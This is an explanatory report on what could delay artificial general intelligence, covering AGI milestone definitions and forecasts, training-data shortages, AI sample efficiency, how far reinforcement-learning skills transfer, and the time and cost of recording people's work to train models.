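# What could delay artificial general intelligence: data gathering, new algorithms and the speed of real-world experiments

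## What an AGI timeline measures and what can delay it

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to take over all AI research will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. That same month, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still gave a median date of 2040 for full automation (reported in Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

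The two forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. The 2027 date concerns AI research alone, while full automation covers far more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also asked Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the earlier forecast, about the same event: AI becoming more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%, and both thought the difference fairly small. For this reason, a timeline is most useful as a probability distribution over dates for a stated milestone. A median gives only the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Erdil's median is 2040, but he also sees a one-in-five chance of upheaval within little more than two years.

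Much of the remaining disagreement is about bottlenecks, which are inputs whose shortage limits progress even when other inputs are plentiful. AI may need data about real work that nobody has collected, or learning algorithms that nobody has found. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time, no matter how skillfully they are designed.

### Four milestones

The choice of milestone can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 for every human occupation becoming fully automatable. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is probably due more to the wording of the questions than to beliefs about AI.

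AGI is the most loosely defined of the common milestones. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are already AGI, because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on psychological test batteries, on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and on a ranked scheme of capabilities did not. Economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and the sources date from 2024 and 2025, so individual verdicts may be out of date.

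Definitions of AGI vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asks for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion. "Nearly all the intellectual work people do" is close to Hassabis's standard and also leaves out physical tasks. Current models still fall short of it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, remarks that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor.

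Because the term is so loose, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly uses narrower milestones. One is the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that is better than the best human researchers at AI research, though not necessarily at anything else. Lifland and colleagues place this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's forecasting model uses a more exact test, in which the AI only has to equal the best researchers. Using 1% of the company's computing power, the AI must match the "research taste" (skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them) of a staff whose researchers are all as good as the top one. It must also be able to do all the company's coding with 5% of that computing power.

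A top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project imagines placing such a system in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It passes if it can then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. This is a higher bar than AGI, which requires breadth at an ordinary professional standard. An AI that has never seen a job still passes if it can learn it during the three months of preparation, so missing data delays the milestone only if gathering the data and learning from it take longer.

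Transformative AI is AI that people deploy cheaply and widely enough to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 2050 for this milestone. Unlike the other three milestones, it requires economic change, so a system could pass every laboratory test of ability without reaching it.

Forecasters often attach separate dates to these milestones. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The second date depends on the first, because Patel expects the automated researchers to do most of the work needed to reach the second milestone.

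### How developers train a current model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. A model learns its skills through training instead of having them programmed by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training changes the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, to improve its performance, and that over very many examples the network builds up internal representations of the patterns in its data.

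Training a language model begins with pre-training. Developers train the network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of passages, most of them written by people for other purposes. They can check progress by measuring how well it predicts text they have held back. Predicting a chemistry textbook well requires some grasp of chemistry, so the model gains knowledge as well as grammar. Pre-training can teach it little about things people seldom write down.

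Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later, during what developers call post-training. The model learns by trial and error, and actions that earn reward become more likely. It practises in an RL environment, a software setting with tasks and automatic scoring. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares this to a video game for AI. In a Pokémon game, for instance, the model can catch creatures, fight and trade, and it earns points based on the outcome. It can play far more rounds than any person could. RL suits mathematics and programming especially well because a computer can often check an answer more easily than find one. Developers also train models on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a person or an AI doing a task.

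According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a growing share of the improvement in models since the start of 2025 has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Earlier gains came mostly from making models larger and pre-training them on more data. The shift changes what developers can run short of. Much of the text for pre-training was already on the internet, but somebody has to build each RL environment or record each trajectory, and this requires knowledge of what good performance looks like in the relevant line of work.

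### Three phases and three kinds of data shortage

In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought divides future progress into three broad phases to locate such shortages.

In the scaling phase, developers carry on much as they do now, with more computing power and more training, until AI matches human researchers at AI research. Davidson says AI has reached that point when a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. This test is easier to pass than the one for a superhuman AI researcher, which compares the AI with a staff of the very best researchers.

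Next comes a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. AI gets better at AI research very fast in this phase, but may improve much more slowly at work in parts of the economy far removed from that research. Erdil's doubts about the early forecasts centre on whether this feedback loop would last long.

During broad deployment, AI becomes expert in thousands of particular occupations by learning from data about each.

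Data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage, a division Davidson credits to Herbie Bradley. Quantity falls short when developers need more of a kind of data they already have, as when they have used every encyclopaedia article. Quality falls short when the examples show the right skill at too low a standard, such as a student's muddled solutions to hard mathematics problems instead of an expert's. Coverage falls short when the data does not contain the skill at all. Davidson's example is the office spreadsheet. A developer may have many finished financial models but no record of the steps an analyst takes to build one.

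Adding more of the wrong sort of data does not fix a gap in coverage, so the three kinds affect the three phases differently. Davidson's assessment follows.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, until AI matches human AI researchers | Already reduces the gains from larger pre-training runs | Already reduces the same gains | Plenty of code, but few records of good research judgement |
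| Software intelligence explosion | No significant shortage | Harder to improve once data surpasses the best that people can supply | Human writing does not cover techniques that AI has just invented |
| Broad deployment | None named | None named | Little data about how people do most jobs |

Davidson thinks the gaps in the first row could significantly delay the automation of AI research, depending on how well skills learned through RL carry over to new tasks. If they carry over poorly, developers may have to build data for most parts of a researcher's work. Davidson is less worried about the gaps in the later rows, which would slow a software intelligence explosion, probably by less than a factor of two, but would not stop it from accelerating. This view assumes that AI researchers would soon discover algorithms that can learn from as little data as people do.

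### Delayed capability and delayed effects

The claim about algorithms is disputed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models will be superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) writes that this will make it far easier to experiment with how models work but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature". If AGI requires a different sort of model, a person or an AI still has to invent it. At the end of 2025 Kokotajlo, whose AGI forecasts are usually among the earliest, named learning continually on the job and learning from little data as especially plausible limits of current methods. However, Kokotajlo doubted that AI needed to overcome either limit before it could dramatically speed up AI research.

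Slow experiments pose a different problem, because better algorithms and more computing power do not necessarily shorten them. They are limited by serial time, the time taken by steps that must happen one after another. A thousand copies of an AI can run a thousand trials at once, but a trial that requires ten years of observation still takes ten years.

Each of these delays may hold back the capability itself or only its effects on the world. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the things people mean by a timeline and separates the time until a system has particular capabilities from the time until some impact in the physical world. A delay to capability moves the date of AGI, while a delay to effects moves only the date of transformative AI.

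Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, described a delay of the first sort to Transformer. AI research draws on many skills that people learn through experience, such as coordinating dozens of lines of research or running computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run yet. Reed thinks AI cannot master the work until somebody turns that knowledge into data, which delays the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher.

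Medicines against ageing illustrate the second sort. Finding out which of them work might take 60 years, because the people taking them have to grow old first. An AI that was already better than every living biologist would still have to wait that long. Transformer found that most people on both sides of the data dispute, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, agree that delays of this sort will remain after AGI.

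Whether a slow experiment delays AGI depends on whether the AI needs the result to acquire a skill. Another example in Transformer's account is training an AI to run a company successfully for decades, which even people cannot predict how to do. Evidence about that would take decades to gather, but human executives lack it too, so an AI could still match them without it. The missing evidence is therefore a weak reason to expect AGI later, though it is a better reason to expect that AI will not quickly surpass people at such work.

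People also disagree widely about how long the effects of AGI will lag behind the capability. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how fast those fields would then advance. On one view, AI improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On another, it must first automate the physical side of making chips and machines, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Sceptics expect research to go modestly faster or to continue at its old pace. People who hold any of these views could give the same date for AGI. Cotra adds that people with the shortest timelines tend to have a milder version of AGI in mind, which makes the wait between AGI and its consequences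 look longer than under a demanding definition.

The delays also interact. An algorithm that could learn a job from as little practice as a person needs would greatly reduce the amount of data to collect, and Davidson relies on this when predicting that broad deployment will be quick. Reed replies that efficient learning does not help where the data does not exist.

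## How much data AI needs to learn a new job

Current AI models learn from far more text than any person does. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) estimates that people hear or read about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Meta trained its 2025 model Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If each word counts as one token, that is 200,000 times as much text as a person hears or reads by adulthood. Qwen 3, a Chinese model from the same year, learned from 36 trillion tokens, or 180,000 times as much as a person. Patel calls the gap close to a millionfold, but that would take 200 trillion training tokens, far more than either model used.

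The gap is also large outside language. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then from 13,300 years of play against itself. A person can become competitive in well under a year. If AI needed that much more practice than people in every occupation, developers would have to gather far more records of work than they have for most jobs.

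### What the comparison leaves out

According to the LessWrong post, most of the gap comes from comparing a new network, which starts with random weights, to people who already know a lot about the world. A learner driver, for example, has spent nearly two decades finding out how objects and people behave. The post cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys or spikes. When they masked all the main visual cues at once, people took more than 20 minutes to finish the game, compared with less than two minutes for the original.

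Patel doubts that much of this prior knowledge comes from evolution, because the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes of information, while the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. The genome has no room for the equivalent of a trained network, but evolution may have supplied a good learning procedure and drives such as curiosity.

In a reply to the post, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that 30 hours of driving lessons are not comparable with everything a self-driving company has recorded. He proposed a fairer test, in which an existing algorithm gets 18 years of games, videos and books, then 30 hours at the wheel. He argued that no known algorithm would learn to drive this way, because if one could, somebody would already have done it. The post's author conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, but did not expect them to look exotic.

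Children also learn through their senses. The post estimates that by the age of 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as 40 trillion tokens of text contain, so by that measure the child has had more data than the model. However, Byrnes and Patel point out that people born blind miss nearly all of this data and are about as intelligent as everyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on gwern.net, makes the same argument about deaf and blind people, who may struggle with language but often reason normally about unfamiliar problems. The volume of sensory data therefore probably explains little of the human advantage. The essay also considers whether children learn quickly because they choose what to explore. In theory this could account for the whole gap, but the things children choose do not look especially informative.

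Size is another possible explanation. The brain has 100 trillion or more connections, against perhaps 5 to 10 trillion weights in the largest current models, and larger networks need less data to reach the same accuracy. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study expressed the trade-off in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to experimental results. Size and data appear in separate terms, so a larger model shrinks only A/N^α. The two terms are about equal when a developer balances size and data to minimize error on a fixed computing budget. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could double without raising the total error. With β at about 0.3, the data term doubles when the data is cut roughly tenfold, because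 2^(1/0.3) is about 10. Patel concludes that size alone cannot close a gap of many thousandfold.

The tenfold limit applies only to models that balance size and data in this way. A model that is very small relative to its data could gain much more from extra size. Tesla's in-car computer has room for roughly 32 billion weights, and the post's author thinks this size restriction is probably a dominant reason self-driving systems need so much data.

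The comparison also doesn't account for the range of subjects a model learns. Its trillions of tokens, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, teach it law, medicine and dozens of programming languages. It would be fairer to compare the data needed for each additional skill, but Patel thinks models would still need more than people do. AI developers hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language.

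### Why weak generalisation creates a need for data in every field

If skill at programming carried over to contract law, developers could train a model on programming, where data is plentiful, and get a competent lawyer at little extra cost. Otherwise, they also need data about contract law, tax, procurement and every other field. Forethought's Tom Davidson treats poor generalisation and poor sample efficiency as almost the same weakness, because both leave AI unskilled wherever data is scarce.

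Developers seem to be buying training data for one skill at a time. Patel notes that data companies advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic reviews of company mergers. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, of an engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects a single failure in a leading model. This is weak evidence that models generalise poorly, because companies would also pay for targeted data if broad training worked fairly well but targeted training worked faster.

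Existing text often cannot fill these gaps in coverage. Reed argues that for most jobs it offers only descriptions and advice, and that learning from it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because published code is an example of the work itself.

RL cannot easily start from nothing either. In a common method, the model attempts each task several times and learns from the differences between its better and worse attempts. If every attempt fails, it learns nothing. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that, under pass-or-fail scoring, a model with a 5% chance of success gets the same result on all eight of its attempts, and so learns nothing, about 66% of the time. Giving partial credit reduces the problem. Developers can also begin by training the model to imitate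 step-by-step records of successful work, which is why Patel expects the demand for expert examples to persist.

### How far skills learned through RL carry over

Studies of smaller models have mostly found poor transfer between fields. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models that had undergone RL with their earlier versions on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields covered by the training and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Training in mathematics improved results in programming, and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. One model trained on finance became worse at legal and medical questions, which suggests that professional fields have less in common than mathematics and programming do.

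Results varied widely between the 18 models, whose developers had used different methods, so Hu and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on subjects that depend on broad knowledge. No copy improved significantly overall outside its own field.

Training in one setting can also damage skills in another. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights in one text-based environment at a time and tested it in others. After training in a simulated online shop, its success rate there rose by 23.6 points, but its success rate at simulated household chores fell from 25.8% to 10.8%. When they added irrelevant details to the shop's pages during training, the rate for chores fell only to 17.8%. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle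 about pushing boxes around a grid, preserved other skills better than training on the household simulation, even though the simulation is more realistic.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) similarly found that gains from training carried over well to easier or harder tasks in the same environment, but less well to new environments. A greater variety of training environments helps. In *EnvFactory* (2026), three small models got better at unfamiliar tasks involving software tools as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75, and improved less between 75 and 85. The second increase was smaller, which may explain some of the slowdown.

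The data company Surge AI got more encouraging results with larger models. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues used RL to train a model with 357 billion weights on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional computer shop. Its pass rate on new tasks in the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its scores on three outside tests of tool use rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points.

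A second Surge experiment tested whether skills transfer between more distant kinds of work. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained a model with 122 billion weights on 363 office tasks, such as handling spreadsheets and calendars. None of the tasks involved software engineering. The model first imitated 3,000 high-scoring trajectories produced by another AI, then practised through RL. Its score on new office tasks rose from 10% to 27.5%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

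After the training, the model formally tested its code in 73.3% of its attempts at the software test, up from 37.5%, and it less often looked up the same information twice. It seems to have learned habits useful in many kinds of work. However, this was a single training run, and its design cannot separate the effect of RL from that of imitation. Surge sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in finding that such data has broad benefits.

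Mehta, Ritchie and Chen found larger gains when they stayed within programming. They gave a model with a trillion weights one round of RL on 1,700 coding tasks, and it improved on all six external coding benchmarks by between 4.7 and 20 points. The largest gain came on a set of 20 very long projects, of which it completed one before the training and five after. The researchers think the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and that the training taught it to finish the work properly, for instance by checking every requirement. The model made eight attempts at each training task, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that Patel describes as normal.

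The Surge models are much larger than those in the less encouraging studies, but size may not explain the difference in results. Hu and colleagues found that larger models transferred no better, though their largest had 32 billion weights. The tests also measured different things. Someone who learns to check work carefully in an office will probably check code more carefully too, but will not learn any medicine from it.

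The content of a model's pre-training data also seems to matter. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) attributes the strong transfer among mathematics, programming and science to the large amount of pre-training text on these subjects. Training on abstract logic, which pre-training text covers thinly, helps little in other subjects. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RL on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as RL on mathematics problems did. These results suggest that RL partly draws out abilities the model already gained in pre-training. If so, more RL on well-covered subjects will do little for a job that the pre-training data hardly covers.

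### The limited stock of human text

The supply of human text for pre-training is finite. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They revised the forecast in 2024, partly because developers had found that well-filtered web pages could replace curated text and that models could learn from the same text several times. They now estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to start using all of it between 2026 and 2032. Llama 4 Scout's training set equals about 13% of that stock.

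AI progress continued after high-quality text became scarce. Davidson thinks progress in 2025 would have been faster with more text, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning (RL) kept up the overall pace. RL also turns the model's own successful attempts into new training data.

Developers and researchers have also found ways to get more from existing text. According to the LessWrong post, training a model on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using the same total amount of new text. The post also describes a 2025 experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained a model to turn each document into a related one, then added the new documents to the training data. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have brought.

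Developers also buy data. Transformer reports that their spending on outside data has climbed over the past two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for computing power. By some estimates, they use around 20% of their computing power to generate data.

As of late 2026, the shortage of text seems to be making progress more expensive rather than setting a fixed limit on it. But ways around the shortage, such as rewriting existing text, work best where text is already plentiful or a computer can check the answers. Rewriting articles about negotiation, for example, does not produce records of actual negotiations.

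### Learning within the context window

A model can also learn while it works, without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. It learns from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents and its own earlier output. A leading model can often pick up a new notation from a single example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the documentation once.

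The model needs so few examples because pre-training has already given it most of the knowledge it needs. The LessWrong post compares this to a child learning the word "zebra". A child who already knows about animals and stripes only has to attach a name to a striped, horse-like animal. The ratio of 200,000 to 1 therefore reflects the data needed to build a model's general knowledge, which developers only have to do once. Each further skill may need much less data, provided that the model can learn it from what fits in the context window.

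A model's context window can hold only a few examples of a long task. Kimi K2.7 Code, the trillion-weight model in Surge's coding experiment, has a window of 262,144 tokens. A successful attempt at one of Surge's office tasks typically takes 80,000 to 100,000 tokens, so the window would hold two or three complete examples. A new employee can see far more examples in the first few months. The model also loses what it learned once the text leaves the window, unless it keeps notes or developers train it further on the material.

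Models may also fail to use the information in front of them. Mehta and colleagues tested leading models from early 2026 in the simulated computer shop, where the models could search its policies, products and customer records. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 30.8% of the tasks. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for a product. It limited its search to ten results and got exactly ten, going back only to 18 November. It then treated the list as complete, although reaching the limit should have prompted another search. These tasks test more than in-context learning, and newer models may do better. Still, RL raised by 11 points the pass rate of the model that Surge trained, so the model learned something from practice that it had not learned from access to the shop's information.

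Davidson also sees large weaknesses in current in-context learning but expects it to improve rapidly once AI does most AI research. Davidson thinks this improvement will probably require models to build new internal concepts as they work, instead of relying on a list of words.

### Whether every field needs vast numbers of expert examples

Patel argues that developers need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every field they want a model to be competent in. The Surge experiments partly support this. Training on a few hundred office tasks and 3,000 trajectories, which came from an AI rather than human experts, produced clear gains. But the trained model still failed more than 70% of new office tasks, and the method relied on another AI that could already do some of the work well. These results show that small data sets can improve a capable model, but not that they can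 make it an expert.

Automation can be profitable even when AI has poor sample efficiency. As Patel acknowledges, a company can spend enormous sums teaching a model one common task and recover the money over billions of uses. The LessWrong post argues that rapid automation could go ahead even if AI permanently needed 100 times as much data as people. Human workers would keep an advantage where gathering data, training the AI and running it cost more than wages, or where the work changes faster than developers can retrain a model. On this view, a shortage of data protects a manager who deals with unfamiliar problems every week much more than a bookkeeper who follows standard procedures.

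Davidson's main reply is that Patel's claim applies only to today's algorithms. Davidson expects automated researchers to find a more efficient learning algorithm, which would let an AI learn a job from examples as few and as messy as those a human trainee learns from. Poor transfer in current models is not strong evidence against this, because a learning algorithm can be far more general than any network trained with it. For example, a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but DeepMind used AlphaZero's learning method to train networks that mastered each game.

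Reed illustrates the objection that efficient learning cannot make up for missing data by asking how well AI would write code if the internet had never existed. Reed guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks most occupations still lack comparable data. This is a strong argument that AI could not learn those jobs from inside a data centre. It is weaker against an AI that can watch people work and practise under supervision, since human trainees learn most jobs that way without a large written record. For such an AI, the main obstacles would be getting access to workplaces and the time needed to gain experience there.

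Davidson's reply also depends on developers first teaching models AI research with today's data-hungry methods. Surge's results suggest that practice on some programming tasks carries over well to others, but none of the experiments tested whether it also teaches a model which research ideas are worth pursuing.

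## How fast data about real work can be gathered

An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would still need something to learn from. For most occupations, somebody would first have to record people at work, and a simple sum gives the time this takes:

collection time = experience needed / (number of recorders × rate)

The experience needed is the amount of recorded work, in person-years, that an AI must study to learn the job. Recorders are the people who record their own work, and the rate is how many person-years of usable experience each one supplies per calendar year. Someone who records every hour of a full-time job has a rate of 1 if all of the recordings are usable.

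Tom Davidson of Forethought considers how long collection would take if the whole world cooperated. In his scenario, 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head-mounted video cameras for four months. They produce about 330 person-years of data per job, as much experience as eight people gain in 40-year careers. Skills specific to one position would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who holds it, and a year of experience would take a year to gather.

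The four-month estimate assumes that AI has become about as good as people at learning from little data. If it instead needed a million examples of a task that takes a full working day, the same 1,000 people would have to record their work for four years (4,000 person-years, at 250 working days a year).

Companies can already record on this scale. *Egocentric-100K*, a collection of first-person video of manual labour, contains 100,405 hours, or about 50 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports a claim by the startup Memories.ai that its network recorded more than a million hours, or 500 person-years, in one month. But these hours are spread over many kinds of work and many people. The average worker in *Egocentric-100K* contributed about seven hours, which implies some 14,200 workers. Such recordings show many ways of doing a task,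 but not how a project develops over months or which early mistakes cause trouble later.

### If the first recordings fail

Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher, thinks even very thorough recording would take much longer to become useful. In an interview with Transformer, he imagined every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, wearing a camera, narrating their work and helping the AI whenever it had problems. Gathering enough data to begin would take months. Reed expects the first attempt to fail, and developers would then need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. These delays could add several years to an AI takeoff.

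With repeated attempts, the sum becomes:

total time = number of rounds × (collection + preparation and training + testing)

In a hypothetical project, each round starts with 1,000 people recording their work for four months. Developers then spend two months labelling the data and training a model, and two more testing it and revising their method. With 10,000 people, recording the same amount of data would take 0.4 months.

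| Rounds | Total with 1,000 recorders | Total with 10,000 recorders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 24 months | 13.2 months |
| 5 | 40 months | 22 months |

Using ten times as many recorders cuts the total time by less than half, because labelling, training and testing still take just as long. Small trials are a cheaper way to save time. If the first two of three rounds used only two weeks of recording each, 1,000 recorders could finish in 17 months. Different occupations can also go through their rounds at the same time, and lessons from one may save a round in another. On these assumptions, failed attempts would add one to three years to Davidson's four months.

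The number of rounds depends on why the first would fail. It might fail because current training methods cannot cope with untidy data. The efficient learner that Davidson expects would not have this problem, but Reed is talking about an earlier stage, when AI still has to master AI research and chipmaking with something like today's methods. They therefore disagree less than one would think from their figures.

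The recordings may also lack the necessary information. Much skill is tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words. A video may show an engineer abandoning a promising experiment, but not the earlier failures that made the engineer suspicious. The narration and consultation in Reed's example would recover some of this knowledge. Copies of an AI could work in many places at once and learn the rest through practice, as trainees do. But each copy would still have to wait for the results of its decisions, and in some jobs mistakes take months to show.

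### Ways to gather data about office work

The simplest method is to record people as they do their normal jobs. In April 2026, Meta introduced software that records its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and takes occasional screenshots, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. A Meta spokesperson said in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) that agents need real examples of everyday computer use, such as navigating drop-down menus. These recordings contain the steps that finished documents leave out, but they also contain interruptions and dead ends, and usually don't show which decisions were good. Transformer concludes that raw recordings of experts are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly.

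Developers get tidier data by paying experts to demonstrate a task. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) describes Project Mercury, in which more than 100 former investment bankers build financial models for OpenAI at $150 an hour. Each contractor writes a prompt in simple terms and builds the corresponding model in Excel, following instructions that cover details such as margin sizes and italics for percentages. Contractors submit about one model a week. A reviewer comments on each model, and the contractor fixes any problems before it enters OpenAI's systems.

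At that pace, 100 contractors would take 30 weeks to produce 3,000 examples, the number of trajectories Surge AI used in its experiment with office tasks. A million examples would take them more than 190 years. Expert demonstrations are therefore practical for an AI that can learn from thousands of examples, but not for one that needs millions. They also leave out some of the job. Junior bankers get a steady stream of requests from their superiors for small changes, and an exercise with one reviewer probably captures little of that.

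For RL environments, experts only have to supply tasks and a way to score them. Mechanize, for example, builds difficult environments out of real software systems. This method can teach skills the experts lack because, as Davidson points out, people can write a task they could not solve themselves, as long as they can check the answer. It works less well when the result is hard to judge, as with a negotiating strategy or a plan for a new department.

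Building good environments also requires scarce experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes environments for several leading AI developers. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. McIntyre told Transformer that this work requires people who are skilled at attacking AI systems, that there are "only so many" top ones to hire, and that rushing would "just produce slop". He has a commercial interest in presenting environments as hard to make. But a shortage of specialists would limit the number of recorders in the calculation, however much a developer could pay.

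The number of environments AI needs depends on how well its skills carry over to new tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a standard list of 18,797 work tasks across 923 occupations. If an environment takes an engineer a week, as in the Mechanize example described earlier, a thousand engineers could build one for every task in about 19 weeks. If skills carried over so poorly that each task required 100 environments, the same engineers would need 36 years. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

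Mercor, which recruits experts to train and test models, found that only 208 of the 923 occupations had a task with at least five prompts in the public benchmarks it examined. Coverage was best in computing and mathematics, where 29 of 36 occupations had such a task, and poor in healthcare, where 12 of 89 did. Mercor counted public tests, not training data, and developers may have private environments for many other occupations. Still, the pattern is consistent with developers concentrating on work a computer can easily check.

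Developers can also learn from deployment, because customers' corrections and complaints show where a model fails. Each copy in use adds data without an extra recorder. However, customers must find the AI useful enough to tolerate its mistakes, so deployment is better for improving a skill than for teaching a new one. Developers also need permission to train on customers' data, and businesses often refuse to give it.

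### What developers spend

The market for such data is growing quickly. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% in a year, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind most AI products. By June, Mercor's annualized revenue was $2 billion. Davidson cites a figure of around $1 billion for Surge AI, but warns that such totals include the companies' margins and less skilled work. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

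These sums buy little of the experience Davidson's scheme requires. Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue, which came to roughly $410 million in the half-year. At Project Mercury's rate of $150 an hour, that would buy 2.7 million hours of work, or nearly 1,400 person-years. The scheme needs about 330 person-years for each occupation, so the money would cover four of the 923.

Recording people in their existing jobs should cost less, because employers already pay their wages. The main expense would be preparing the recordings. An industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* estimated that, for robot training, preparing an hour of footage costs 500 to 700 yuan, while capturing it costs about 100 yuan. At those prices, Davidson's scheme would cost roughly $55–75 billion for all 923 occupations. Developers could probably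 afford that over a few years, given what they already spend on computing power, and automatic labelling would lower the price. The same expert's estimates suggest that footage made to one customer's requirements is hard to sell to another, so suppliers may hesitate to record data before they have an order.

### Physical skills

AGI only has to do intellectual work, so a shortage of robot data does not necessarily delay it. Such a shortage is more likely to delay transformative AI, because much of the economy consists of making, moving and maintaining things.

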